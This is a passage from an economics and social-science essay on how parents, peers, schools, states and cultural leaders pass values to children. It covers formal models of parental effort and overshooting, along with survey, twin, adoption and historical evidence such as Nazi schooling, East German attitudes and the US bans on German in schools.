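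Measure everything as a distance from the mainstream, and suppose that all descendants multiply their preferred distance by some number C when they act. The parent's best response is then to multiply hers by [1 − δ(αC)²]/(1 − δαC). In equilibrium this must equal C itself, which gives

**C = [1 − √(1 − 4δα(1 − α))] / [2δα(1 − α)]**

Suppose a mother would like to visit the temple 10 times a month in a society where nobody else goes. With α = 0.75 and δ = 0.9, C is about 1.27, so she goes about 12.7 times. Her child would like to go 0.75 times as often as she does, or about 9.6 times, compared with 7.5 if the mother had gone only 10 times.

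| Generation | Preferred visits without overshooting | Preferred visits with overshooting | Actual visits with overshooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 8.1 |

The mother's generation and the next five go to the temple more often than she wanted to. Their preferences still move toward the mainstream, but by 4.5 percent per generation instead of 25 percent. If α is above one-half, parents who care enough about distant descendants can make this drift as slow as they like, but they never reverse it. If a mother's child ended up more extreme than she was, she would expect each later generation to move even further from what she wants, so she would not push her child that far.

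Parents with less influence gain much less from overshooting. C is the same for α = 0.25 as for α = 0.75, so a mother with α = 0.25 also goes 12.7 times. Her child then wants to go only 3.2 times, which is just 0.7 more than if she had not overshot.

If the mainstream is also a group of parents trying to pass on their values, both groups overshoot their own preferences more, yet their preferences converge faster across generations. For example, when parents care only about their own and their children's behavior and α = 0.75, a mother who prefers 10 acts at 10.9 against a fixed mainstream, and her child prefers 8.2. If she instead faces a group that prefers −10 and reacts to her, she acts at 12.1, but her child prefers only 6.1 because the other group's behavior pulls the child's preference further from hers.

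Overshooting can also drive generations apart. Michaeli and Wu (2022), in *Fighting polarization with (parental) internalization*, consider parents who expect other children to press their child to conform. If these parents instill an extreme value, the child may end up behaving about as they want. According to Bisin and Verdier, this can make values diverge endlessly under some conditions.

As a simplified example, suppose peers pull behavior a tenth of the way toward an average of 0. A parent whose own value is 10 instills a value of 11.1 so that the child will act at 10. The child keeps that value and later wants a grandchild to act at 11.1, which requires instilling 12.3. After ten generations the value is 28.7. Society moderates only behavior in this case, whereas in the temple example it also weakens the next generation's values.

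Penalties for standing out may therefore make people either less or more extreme. In *Multigenerational Transmission of Culture*, a penalty on adults makes every generation less extreme. The mother who acts at 10.9 would act at 8.6 if the penalty for distance from the mainstream had half the weight of her own preference. Pressure on children while they are young could have the opposite effect, according to the same paper.

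Michaeli and Wu also find a limit to overshooting. Conformity pressure is unpleasant for a child with extreme values, and parents who give enough weight to this discomfort instill more conformist values to spare the child. Michaeli and Wu suggest that governments could reduce polarization by making parents more aware of the discomfort.

### Values that serve the child

Parents may also instill a value simply because it will benefit the child. In another model by Agostinelli and colleagues, parents have no paternalistic motive, and a work ethic makes people more productive as managers but not as laborers. Suppose managers earn 2 per unit of output and laborers earn 1. A work ethic that adds 0.2 units to a manager's output raises a child's expected income by 0.24, and one that adds 0.4 units raises it by 0.56, partly because more children then become managers. If teaching a work ethic costs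 the parent 0.2 and raises the child's chance of acquiring it by 50 percentage points, only the second is worth teaching. Parents who lack a work ethic find it harder to teach, so different classes can end up with different values even though every parent wants the same thing for their child.

Honesty is a harder case, since it seems to benefit other people and harm the child. Adriani and Sonderegger (2009), in *Why do parents socialize their children to behave pro-socially?*, show how it could still benefit the child. Each child, once grown, decides whether to trust one stranger and whether to honor the trust of another. Suppose that when one person trusts another, both gain 3 if the trust is honored, but the betrayer gains 4 and the victim loses 2 if it is betrayed. Without trust, neither gains or loses anything.

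If everyone could see how many people were honest, a dishonest person in an honest society would trust others and betray them, earning 3 + 4 = 7, while an honest person would earn 3 + 3 = 6. Parents who cared only about income would therefore raise dishonest children, so nobody would trust anybody and everyone would earn nothing.

Adriani and Sonderegger assume instead that parents know how costly it is to raise an honest child in their society, and children do not. When the cost is low, all parents teach honesty, and when it is high, none do. Children can then infer from their own values what other people are like. An honest child trusts strangers and earns 6. A dishonest child in the same society wrongly concludes that others are dishonest too, refuses to trust them, and earns only the 4 from betrayal. Because honesty now raises the child's income by 2, a parent who values that income as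 much as her own will pay up to 2 to instill it. In general, honesty raises the child's income only if betrayal pays less than twice as much as honored trust.

The argument depends on parents having no easier way to inform a child. A parent who could convince the child that most people are honest would have no reason to make the child honest as well. The model also doesn't guarantee honesty, because parents who expect others not to teach it won't teach it either.

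Adriani and Sonderegger present their theory as a complement to imperfect empathy, which they think can become circular. Under imperfect empathy, a parent with self-destructive values would pass them on because a self-destructive life looks best by those values, but this doesn't explain why anyone holds them. In Adriani and Sonderegger's theory, a parent's values don't affect what the parent teaches.

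Parents with imperfect empathy may keep teaching a value after it stops raising the child's income, while parents who care only about that income will drop it. In the basic model of imperfect empathy, parents try harder when their value is rare, whereas parents in Adriani and Sonderegger's model teach honesty only when they expect other parents to do so. A parent who teaches honesty where others cheat is therefore better evidence for imperfect empathy than one who teaches it where others are honest.

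## How much children's values resemble their parents', as measured

Surveys can measure how much parents pass on their values by asking parents and their children the same questions. The usual measure of resemblance is a correlation, which is 0 if children are no more like their own parents than like other children's parents, and 1 if a parent's answer predicts the child's exactly.

In the two-trait model, if a-parents and b-parents have the same τ, the correlation between parents and children equals τ, because the probability that a child holds a is higher by τ if the parent holds a than if the parent holds b. A correlation of 0.3 would therefore mean that τ is 0.3, but only if nothing else made children resemble their parents.

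### Religion, politics and taste in music

Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and colleagues (1982), in *Theory and Observation in Cultural Transmission*, surveyed Stanford students, their parents and their friends, and concluded that the family mostly determines religion and politics. Beliefs and habits, such as reading horoscopes or drinking coffee, passed from parent to child less reliably. According to *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, the influences of mother and father were mostly additive, so two parents with the same trait had no more effect than the sum of their separate influences.

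The study was small, with answers from both parents for only 203 students and from two friends for 98. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues repeated it on a larger scale between 2020 and 2023, with 1,905 students at the University of Western Australia and 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends (*Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, 2026). They combined most of the answers to 27 questions into eight scores, such as a religiosity score that covers belief in a god, identifying with a religion and attending ceremonies.

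| Score | Correlation of parent and student | Correlation of friend and student | Students on the same side of the average as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.59 | 0.41 | 70% |
| Politics (left to right) | 0.31 | 0.24 | 60% |
| Environmentalism | 0.30 | 0.29 | 60% |
| Health habits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 57% |
| Screen use | 0.17 | 0.23 | 55% |
| Social life | 0.14 | 0.23 | 54% |
| Music | 0.10 | 0.12 | 53% |
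| Reading | 0.08 | 0.11 | 53% |

The last column converts the parents' correlations into percentages, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Chance alone would give 50 percent. Even in politics, where people often take family influence for granted, knowing a parent's position raises the accuracy of a guess about the student to only about 60 percent.

The Stanford correlations between parents and students were 0.57 for religion and 0.32 for politics, almost the same as in Australia forty years later. The correlations between friends were lower at Stanford than in Australia, at 0.20 for religion and 0.16 for politics. Tamariz and colleagues suggest that friends now communicate more, or that international students in Perth recruited friends from their own country. Part of the difference may also arise because the Stanford survey mostly used single yes-or-no questions, which are noisier than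 combined scores. However, that noise should have lowered the correlations between parents and students too.

Tamariz and colleagues also estimated how much parents and friends each contribute. They classified everyone as above or below average on each score and fitted a model in which the effects of parents and friends add together. A student whose parents and friends are all less religious than average has a 10 percent chance of being more religious than average. Religious parents add 42 percentage points and religious friends add 18, so a student with both has a 70 percent chance. For right-wing politics, the baseline is 14 percent, parents add 19 points and friends add 21. Friends seem to matter about as much as parents in politics, but much less than parents in religion.

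These students earned course credit for taking part, 72 percent were women, and many recruited no relatives. Students on bad terms with their parents were probably less likely to send them the questionnaire, which would make parents and children look more alike than they are.

### Risk and trust

Economists have mostly studied attitudes that affect economic decisions. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2008) compares 3,751 people with both of their parents, using the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey. Respondents rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and said how much they agreed with statements such as "In general, one can trust people." In separate experiments with real money, answers to these questions had predicted who chose a lottery over a safe payment and who handed money to a stranger.

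Dohmen and colleagues found that when one parent's willingness to take risks was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, the child's was about 0.16 standard deviations higher, with the other parent's attitude held constant. Mothers and fathers had equal effects on children's willingness to take risks, but mothers had more effect on trust. The figures barely changed when the researchers controlled for income, schooling, religion, health and region.

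Children also resembled their parents in which kinds of risk they were more willing to take. If a parent was bolder about driving than about money, the child tended to be too. This makes it unlikely that the resemblance comes only from a shared family habit of ticking high or low numbers. Still, with two effects of 0.16, both parents' answers together account for less than a tenth of the differences in children's willingness to take risks.

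### Resemblance without teaching

In the Australian survey, the students' friends resembled the students' grandparents in religiosity and politics. A likely explanation is that families and friends come from the same communities, since few of the friends would have learned their religion from the students' grandparents. A Protestant student, for example, would have Protestant friends whose own families are also Protestant.

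In *When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents*, McElreath and Strimling (2008) object that the parent-child correlations in the Stanford survey could arise because children learn from other adults who resemble their parents and whom the survey left out. For example, a Catholic's daughter may have learned her faith at a Catholic school. They also cite Aunger's research on food taboos in the Ituri Forest in central Africa, where children first acquired taboos from their parents, but later learning among adults greatly affected who avoided which foods. Aunger also found that people tend to credit their parents when custom requires it, so asking them where they learned something doesn't solve the problem.

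Spouses also resemble each other. Dohmen and colleagues found that newly married couples were about as similar as other couples, so people must mostly choose partners like themselves instead of growing alike. Because spouses are similar, measuring only one parent overstates that parent's influence. When Dohmen and colleagues left one parent out of the calculation, the other's apparent effect rose by about half, from 0.16 to roughly 0.24.

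Children may also influence their parents. *One way or another…or both*, which followed adolescents and their parents over time, found that adolescents influenced left-wing fathers' attitudes toward integration policies. In a survey taken at a single point in time, the resulting agreement would look like the father's influence on the child.

Finally, parents and children share genes, so some of their resemblance may not come from upbringing. Genes cannot determine a person's religious denomination, but they may affect how anxious or sociable someone is, and so how willing that person is to take risks or trust strangers. Conversely, *Cultural versus biological inheritance* notes that learning from parents can make a trait look highly heritable.

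### Twins and adopted children

Twin studies try to separate genes from upbringing by comparing identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest method estimates how much of the variation is due to genes by doubling the difference between the two groups' correlations. If identical twins correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.30, genes account for 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 40 percent of the variation. The remaining 10 points of similarity between identical twins come from the "shared environment", meaning whatever else makes siblings in the same home alike. The last 50 percent is the "non-shared environment", which covers friends and experiences only one twin had, parents treating twins differently, and measurement error.

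In *The intergenerational transmission of risk and trust attitudes*, Spörlein, Kristen and Schmidt (2024) applied a refined version of this method to about 2,000 pairs of German twins aged around 17 and 23, using the same questions as Dohmen and colleagues. For willingness to take risks, they attributed 33 percent of the variation to genes, none to the shared environment and 67 percent to the non-shared environment. For trust, the figures were 43, 5 and 52 percent. They conclude that genetic similarity explains what researchers had taken for teaching within families.

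The conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. Suppose teaching alone produced Dohmen and colleagues' effect of 0.16 per parent. Two siblings would then be alike only because each had independently moved a little toward the same parents, so their similarity would depend on the square of 0.16. With two parents, this comes to between 5 and 8 percent of the variation, depending on how alike the parents are. About 2,000 pairs of twins are too few to distinguish that share reliably from zero.

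Spörlein and colleagues also added the parents' attitudes to the twin model. The genetic share fell, which they interpret as evidence that parents and children are alike because of genes. But both twins have the same parents, so this step removes the same amount of similarity from identical and fraternal pairs. The method calculates the genetic share from the difference between the two kinds of pairs, which doesn't change. The reduction should therefore come out of the shared environment's share. For risk, that share was already zero and the method doesn't allow it to become negative, so the genetic share falls instead. This would happen whether parents had passed on the attitude through genes or by teaching.

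In the twin study, parents and children were less alike in their attitudes to risk than the twin comparison would predict. If genes account for 33 percent of the variation in a simple additive way, they alone should produce an effect of about half that, or 0.165, for each parent. This is almost exactly Dohmen and colleagues' 0.16, but the effects in the twin families were about half to three-quarters smaller. Perhaps some genes matter only in combinations that identical twins share and parents rarely pass on whole, or perhaps identical twins grow alike by spending so much time together. In either case, the twin figures would overstate how much children inherit from their parents. The second explanation conflicts with the standard method's assumption that identical twins do not have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins, but Spörlein and colleagues cite evidence that this assumption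 holds for many traits.

Twin studies have typically attributed about 50 percent of the variation in political attitudes to genes, according to *An Exploration of the Differential Effects of Parents' Authoritarianism Dimensions*. Adoption studies test the effect of upbringing more directly, because adopted children inherit no genes from the parents who raise them. In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, Willoughby and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. They found both genetic and non-genetic transmission from both parents for most of the seven attitudes they measured. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while parents' non-genetic influence was largest for political orientation and egalitarianism.

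Upbringing can influence political views well into adulthood. Adoption studies have their own weaknesses. Agencies choose who may adopt, so adoptive parents tend to differ less from one another than parents in general do, and some agencies match children to families.

In religion, the result depends on what researchers measure. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* (2011), describes a study of more than 7,000 adult Australian twins in which identical and fraternal twins were equally and highly likely to share a religion, as one would expect if upbringing mattered a lot and genes didn't matter at all. A study of almost 2,000 adult twins from Minnesota, some of whom grew up apart, found that upbringing had little or no effect on interest in religious activities. Parents apparently have a strong influence on whether a child becomes a Catholic or a Baptist, and much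 less on whether the child still goes to church in middle age. The correlation of 0.59 in the Australian student survey combines religious affiliation with religious activity, and most of the students were around 21, when their parents' influence may not yet have faded.

### Effort inferred from American marriages

None of these studies tests whether minority parents try harder to pass on their values, as Bisin and Verdier's theory of cultural substitution predicts. Bisin, Topa and Verdier looked for this effect in *Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States* (2004), using the General Social Survey, which has interviewed American adults since 1972. They could not observe parents' effort, so they took the theory's equations for marriage and child-rearing and searched for the levels of intolerance that best reproduced how often people married within their faith and how often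 their children kept it.

The method works because religious groups make up different shares of the population in different places. Suppose parents have an intolerance of 0.6. Where their group is 10 percent of the population, the theory predicts an effort of 0.54, and 59 percent of their children end up in the faith. Where the group is 50 percent, the predicted effort falls to 0.30, and 65 percent of their children end up in the faith. If parents there still made an effort of 0.54, the share would be 77 percent. A success rate that hardly rises with a group's share of the population is therefore a sign of cultural substitution.

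Bisin, Topa and Verdier found that American data are consistent with Protestants, Catholics and Jews strongly preferring children of their own faith and going to considerable trouble to raise them in it. They also found that projecting current intermarriage rates forward in a straight line is misleading, because a shrinking group makes more effort to pass on its faith, which slows its decline.

The estimates show that the theory can account for the data, but not that parents behave as it describes. A Jewish family in a mostly Protestant state may live in a neighborhood with many other Jewish families, where the children often meet Jewish adults. A calculation based on the state's population would then count the neighbors' influence as the parents' effort. This matters less if the parents moved there for the children's sake, since choosing a neighborhood is also a form of effort, but people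 also settle near relatives or work.

### People who change and people who are replaced

Children can resemble their parents closely even as their society moves away from the parents' values. Australian figures for religiosity give an example. If half the parents in one generation were religious by the survey's standard, and the estimated influences of parents, friends and everything else stayed the same, 38 percent of that generation's children and 32 percent of its grandchildren would be religious, and the share would eventually settle at 25 percent. Religious parents would still have a strong influence, but other influences would cause the decline. In this sample, those influences make students with religious parents and friends three times as likely to turn out non-religious as students with non-religious parents and friends are to turn out religious. These numbers could exaggerate the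 decline, since some students may become more religious as they age.

A society's average values can change because individuals change their minds or because older people die and younger people with different values replace them. The second process, called cohort replacement, is slow. If adult life lasts 60 years, a sixth of all adults are replaced each decade. If 30 percent of the people who die supported a policy and 60 percent of the new adults support it, replacement raises support by only 5 percentage points in ten years.

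Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a way to tell lasting changes of mind from passing ones, using people who answered the same question three times. Imagine a woman who rates her support for some policy at 3 out of 7 and two years later at 5. If she has really changed her mind, the best prediction for her third answer is 5. If she has a settled view and her answers merely vary around it, both earlier answers are equally informative and the best prediction is 4. In general, the prediction is

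φ × (second answer) + (1 − φ) × (first answer)

where φ is 1 if all change lasts and ½ if none does. (The full version also lets answers drift toward the population's average.) Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions that the General Social Survey had asked between 2006 and 2014. The results mostly fit settled views better. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, in public behavior and on prominent issues.

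This supports the models' assumption that people form their values early and keep them, but four-year panels can miss slow change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023) used much longer panels and found that lasting change in adulthood was more common than the shorter panels had suggested.

Some shifts are also too fast for cohort replacement to explain. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 60 percent in 2015. About a third of adults would have been replaced in those 19 years. Many people must have changed their minds, because even if everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and every new adult had supported it, support would have risen by only 32 points, slightly less than it did.

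### Why some peoples hold on to tradition

Whether children should follow their parents depends on how fast the world changes. McElreath and Strimling modeled a population in which some individuals work out for themselves what to do, some copy a random adult and some copy a parent. In any generation, the environment may change and make all earlier behavior useless. If the right behavior leads to more children, parents are better models than other adults, because people who behave that way are more likely to be parents. If working things out for themselves leaves individuals with 7 percent fewer offspring, copying parents wins out in the long run when the environment changes in fewer than 7 percent of generations. When change is more frequent, some individuals do better by learning for themselves, and copying any adult can spread their discoveries faster than copying parents.

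Copying parents loses its advantage over copying other adults if the only benefit of the right behavior is that it helps children survive to adulthood, because every adult a child could copy has survived.

Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, tested a related idea from evolutionary anthropology, that people value tradition more if their ancestors' environment changed little from one generation to the next. They divided the years 500 to 1900 into 20-year generations, measured how much the climate varied between generations, and matched the results to the places where the ancestors of today's populations lived. Populations whose ancestors had less stable climates now consider tradition less important, and their customs have persisted less. For example, Indigenous groups in the United States and Canada whose ancestors had less stable climates are less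 likely to speak their traditional language.

Giuliano and Nunn did not observe how parents raised children in the intervening centuries. Places with unstable climates may also have had more migration, trade or war, any of which could have weakened tradition.

### Traces of distant events

Other economists have studied how particular historical events affect values today. Bisin and Verdier list medieval city-states, Ottoman rule and the West African slave trade among the causes whose effects seem to have lasted for centuries. In the best-known of these studies, *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), Nunn and Wantchekon found that Africans whose ethnic groups lost more people to the slave trade trust their relatives, neighbors and local governments less today. Losses among people's ancestors mattered more than losses in the place where they now live, which suggests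 that families or ethnic groups passed the distrust down.

The economist Morgan Kelly has challenged such findings in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighboring places resemble each other in many ways, so a hundred neighboring districts provide much less independent evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. Ordinary statistical tests don't account for this. Kelly replaced the historical cause in each of 27 published studies with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map. In most cases, the random numbers explained the modern outcome at least as well as the real history did. Climate also varies smoothly, so researchers like Giuliano and Nunn have to address the same problem.

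Kelly also pointed out that Nunn and Wantchekon's result stops being statistically significant without respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, where slave raids were heavy and trust is low. Excluding these countries as outliers is hard to justify, because they provide about a quarter of the sample and Nigeria is the most populous country in Africa. But the finding does rest largely on one region, which may have low trust for some other reason.

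Parent-child correlations are too low for family resemblance alone to explain such long persistence. If each generation resembled only the one before, even a correlation as high as the 0.59 for religiosity would shrink to about 0.005 after ten generations, or roughly 250 years. In real families, resemblance fades somewhat more slowly, but still too fast to preserve an attitude for centuries. In the Australian survey, grandparents and students correlated at 0.43 in religiosity, whereas transmission through the parents alone would give 0.34.

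A community's average values can stay the same even when children don't copy their parents, because those children copy other people in the same place. Contact between communities reduces the differences between them. If 5 percent of the people whom children copy in each of two regions come from the other region, the gap between the regions shrinks by a tenth every generation, to about a third of its original size after ten. For a difference to last much longer, children must learn almost entirely within their own group, or newcomers must adopt local values. Laws, churches and schools could also preserve the difference by instilling the old value in each new generation, whatever the parents believe.

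## Schools, states and religious leaders as shapers of values

In the basic model, a child whose parents fail to pass on their trait copies a random adult, so a child of minority parents may still pick up the parents' trait from someone else. A state with compulsory schools can replace many of these random adults with a single curriculum, which can promote one trait even if few people hold it.

Suppose that a share s of the children whose parents fail learn trait b at school, while the rest copy random adults as before. Parents know this and choose their effort accordingly. With the earlier intolerances of 0.6 for a and 0.3 for b, the long-run mixture depends on s as follows:

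| Share learning b at school (s) | Long-run effort of a-parents | Long-run share holding a |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 66.7% |
| 20% | 0.39 | 44.7% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 15.6% |
| 60% or more | 0.60 | 0% |

Parents with trait a try up to three times as hard as before, but their trait still disappears once s reaches 0.6. That value equals their intolerance, which is the upper limit on their effort, while the school's influence doesn't change as the trait becomes rare. Cultural substitution therefore protects a minority from a large majority, but not from a school that reaches enough of the minority's children. With a single curriculum, one error or one change of government also affects a whole generation at once.

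### Leaders with aims of their own

A church or a political movement usually has less control over whom children meet, but it can change how much parents care. Bisin and Verdier describe several models with a "cultural leader", who has aims for the group as a whole and can foresee how parents' efforts will change the next generation.

In the model of Hauk and Mueller (2015), in *Cultural Leaders and the Clash of Civilizations*, the leader first influences people's intolerance. Parents then choose their effort by the usual formula, and trait a settles at its long-run share q\*. A proselytizing leader of group a wants this share to be as large as possible. A rent-seeking leader profits from the parents' effort itself, for instance because they pay for religious lessons, and so maximizes the group's total effort:

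**q\*τa = [ΔVa / (ΔVa + ΔVb)]² × ΔVb**

Both kinds of leader want a-parents to be more intolerant. They can make life with trait a better, perhaps with festivals and good schools, or make trait b look worse. They can also provoke the other group. The table compares the long-run results, starting from the usual 0.6 and 0.3.

| Leader's action | Share holding a | Effort per a-parent | Total effort of a-parents | Change in an a-parent's payoff |
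|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0 |
| Improve life with a by 0.3 | 75% | 0.225 | 0.169 | +0.280 |
| Make b look worse by 0.3 | 75% | 0.225 | 0.169 | −0.020 |
| Provoke b-parents until their intolerance is 0.6 | 50% | 0.300 | 0.150 | −0.075 |

A leader gains equally from improving life with trait a and from disparaging trait b, but only the first is good for the followers. Provoking outsiders shrinks the group, so a proselytizing leader would avoid it. A rent-seeking leader may gain from it, because parents in a smaller group each try harder to pass on their culture. By this formula, provocation benefits such a leader only while the group is a majority. Hauk and Mueller conclude that leaders help people by supplying culture and harm them by amplifying disagreement.

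In another model from the same survey, by Verdier and Zenou, a leader decides when to spend money encouraging parents to pass on the group's trait. A unit of spending increases the trait's growth in proportion to q(1 − q)², where q is the group's share of the population. The effect is greatest when the share is one third. It falls to about 30 percent of that maximum at a share of 5 percent, because there are few parents to respond, and to about 6 percent of the maximum at a share of 90 percent, because few outsiders are left to win over. A leader may therefore spend nothing on a very small or very large group. For groups in between, the best plan may be to move the share to a target as fast as possible and then hold it there.

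Leaders may also care about their followers' income. Prummer and Siedlarek (2016), in *Community Leaders and the Preservation of Cultural Traits*, model immigrant communities whose distinctive culture affects what they earn. In the model, a community with a leader does not fully integrate, and the leader chooses a more distinctive culture where productivity is high or the community is closely connected.

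Religious groups also face free riding, because every family benefits from a lively congregation but would rather leave the work to others. To prevent this, organizations in a model by Carvalho require a minimum level of participation and exclude people who don't comply. Groups with more intolerant traits set stricter rules. Carvalho and Sacks add that a leader could radicalize a community by forming a small, extreme club and then provoking discrimination against the whole community, which leaves moderates with fewer outside ties. According to Bisin and Verdier, competition between clubs rules this strategy out.

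### Three governments that changed young people's views

Nazi Germany devoted much of its schooling to racial hatred and made membership in the Hitler Youth compulsory. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006. They compared people born in different decades, excluding anyone with foreign parents or grandparents. They counted people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most extreme answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

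About 10 percent of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with about 4 percent of all respondents. After controlling for education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth found that people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it than everyone else, and 3.9 points more likely than others born before 1950. They were between 6 and 15 years old when the war ended.

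The effect was stronger where antisemitism was already common. Between 1890 and 1912, several parties ran on an exclusively anti-Jewish program. In towns where they had won no votes, the estimated share of committed antisemites was 4.3 percentage points higher among people born in the 1930s than among others. Where they had won 10 percent of the vote, the difference was 8.3 points. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that people more readily accept what confirms their beliefs. Antisemitic parents may also have repeated the lessons at home while other parents contradicted them. This looks like cultural complementarity, in which home and school reinforce each other.

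The numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per person did not predict where people born in the 1930s became more antisemitic. Voigtländer and Voth therefore attribute most of the increase to schools and youth organizations. They infer this by elimination, because schools and youth organizations reached children everywhere, leaving no region without them for comparison. People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat as children, but it is hard to see why this would have increased antisemitism most in towns with a history of antisemitic voting.

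Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) compared East and West Germans after reunification in *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*. They found that East Germans favored state intervention more, and that the difference was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* reports the gap in 1997 for five questions about state support for groups such as the unemployed, the sick and the old. If half of comparable West Germans favored state involvement, these estimates imply that 64 to 67 percent of East Germans did.

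Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln predicted that the difference would disappear in one to two generations. In *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023) found that it still existed 27 years after reunification and was narrowing more slowly than before. Between 2002 and 2017 it narrowed mainly because younger people replaced older ones. Evidence from people born after reunification suggests that parents passed their attitudes on, so a state's influence may continue through families after the state has gone.

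Under communism, East Germans had decades of experience with state employers and state services as well as schools, and reunification left many of them dependent on transfers from the West. Millions of people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who stayed may have been more favorable to the state from the start.

A Chinese textbook reform provides a cleaner test of schooling alone. The government introduced a new curriculum in different provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010, so students of nearly the same age studied different books. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used government documents to identify the attitudes the reform was meant to produce, found the corresponding changes in the textbooks, and surveyed students. Those who had studied the new curriculum viewed China's governance more positively, held different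 views on democracy and were more skeptical of free markets. The evidence that their behavior changed was mixed, and some may only have learned which answers the authorities prefer.

### The ban on German in American schools

During and after the First World War, American states tried to make immigrants' children more American by restricting the languages used in schools. In 1919 alone, sixteen states made English the only language of instruction. Several states specifically barred German from their schools. In *Backlash*, Fouka (2020) found that the German-American children affected were, as adults, less likely to volunteer in the Second World War, more likely to marry other German Americans and more likely to give their children decidedly German names. These are choices people made years later, so they are better evidence of lasting identity than survey answers.

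Parents seem to have made up for what the schools no longer taught. Fouka (2023) bases this on a comparison of states with and without a ban on German in schools, looking at how enrollment in schools and Sunday schools changed between 1916 and 1921 and how many church services were in German. She argues that families with an oppositional attitude invested more in their culture at home, and that their children's influence on one another amplified the effect.

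Under the basic effort formula, parents can more than make up for the loss. Suppose parents have an intolerance of 0.9, and 30 percent of the adults their child might copy share their trait. They make an effort of 0.63, and 74 percent of their children end up with the trait. If a ban halves the 30 percent to 15, they raise their effort to 0.77, and the share of their children with the trait rises to 80 percent. Parents with an intolerance of 0.4 also try harder after the ban, but their share falls from 50 to 44 percent. In this model, a ban can backfire only among parents whose intolerance is above one-half.

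Most language laws did not backfire. Lleras-Muney and Shertzer studied English-only laws in general. According to a summary by SIOE, a society for research on institutions and organizations, they found very little effect on the average immigrant child's fluency, schooling or later army service. Most children were learning English quickly anyway. The laws did improve English literacy among children in city centers and children whose parents were illiterate or did not speak English. Fouka also lists successes, including nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia, where school language policy made the population more uniform.

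Whether families agreed with what schools taught probably explains part of why some policies succeeded and others backfired. Nazi schools had the greatest effect where local people already shared the prejudice, while the ban on German contradicted what many children learned at home. German Americans also had their own churches and Sunday schools, whereas the Nazi state required children to attend its schools and join its youth organization.

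Reaching children early does not guarantee that they will adopt the intended values. The Nazi curriculum and the American ban both reached children in elementary school but had opposite results. In East Germany, the effect was larger among older people, so the length of exposure may matter as much as the age at which it begins.

The ban also singled out one group just after a war with its country of origin, and families could easily have taken it as an insult. Laws that required English of all immigrants were less targeted. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two American studies measured different outcomes in different populations, and nobody has varied only the hostility of a policy.

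### The child's part in a backlash

Children may also resist on their own account. Bisin and Verdier describe a model of oppositional identity, in which some members of a minority define themselves against the mainstream. Let q be the share of the minority with this attitude. An oppositional person chooses how much effort v to put into affirming it, perhaps through dress, speech or a refusal to do well at school. Each unit of effort makes meeting another oppositional person more rewarding by β and meeting a mainstream person less unpleasant by γ. If the effort costs v²/2, the best choice is

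**v = βq + γ(1 − q)**

If β is larger than γ, people affirm their identity more when it is common, which Bisin and Verdier call cultural conformity. If γ is larger, they affirm it more when it is rare, which is cultural distinction. With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.6, for example, effort is 0.56 when 10 percent of the community is oppositional and 0.28 when 80 percent is.

Discrimination could increase γ by giving people more to defend themselves against. Suppose oppositional parents have a basic intolerance of 0.2 and mainstream parents 0.4. If children could not affirm an identity, a third of the community would be oppositional in the long run. With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.6, the share is 37.5 percent, and it rises to 40.5 percent if γ rises to 1. The share rises because oppositional parents have more reason to pass on an attitude their children will find rewarding. But mainstream parents also try harder,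 because they regard their children's effort at opposition as wasted, and this keeps the share below one-half in this example.

Under conformity, the model can have more than one stable outcome, so two similar communities could end up with very different levels of opposition. The original 2011 version also includes racism among the majority. As Bisin summarizes it in *Culture and Institutions*, an oppositional culture becomes more likely as harassment increases.

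Some evidence supports distinction. Bisin and coauthors found that ethnic and religious identities in Britain might be more intense in mixed neighborhoods than in segregated ones, but this does not establish that contact intensifies identity, since people choose where to live. The 2026 survey by Bisin and Verdier also cites research on how Mexican-American adolescents reacted to a 1994 California ballot measure that would have denied public services to undocumented immigrants.

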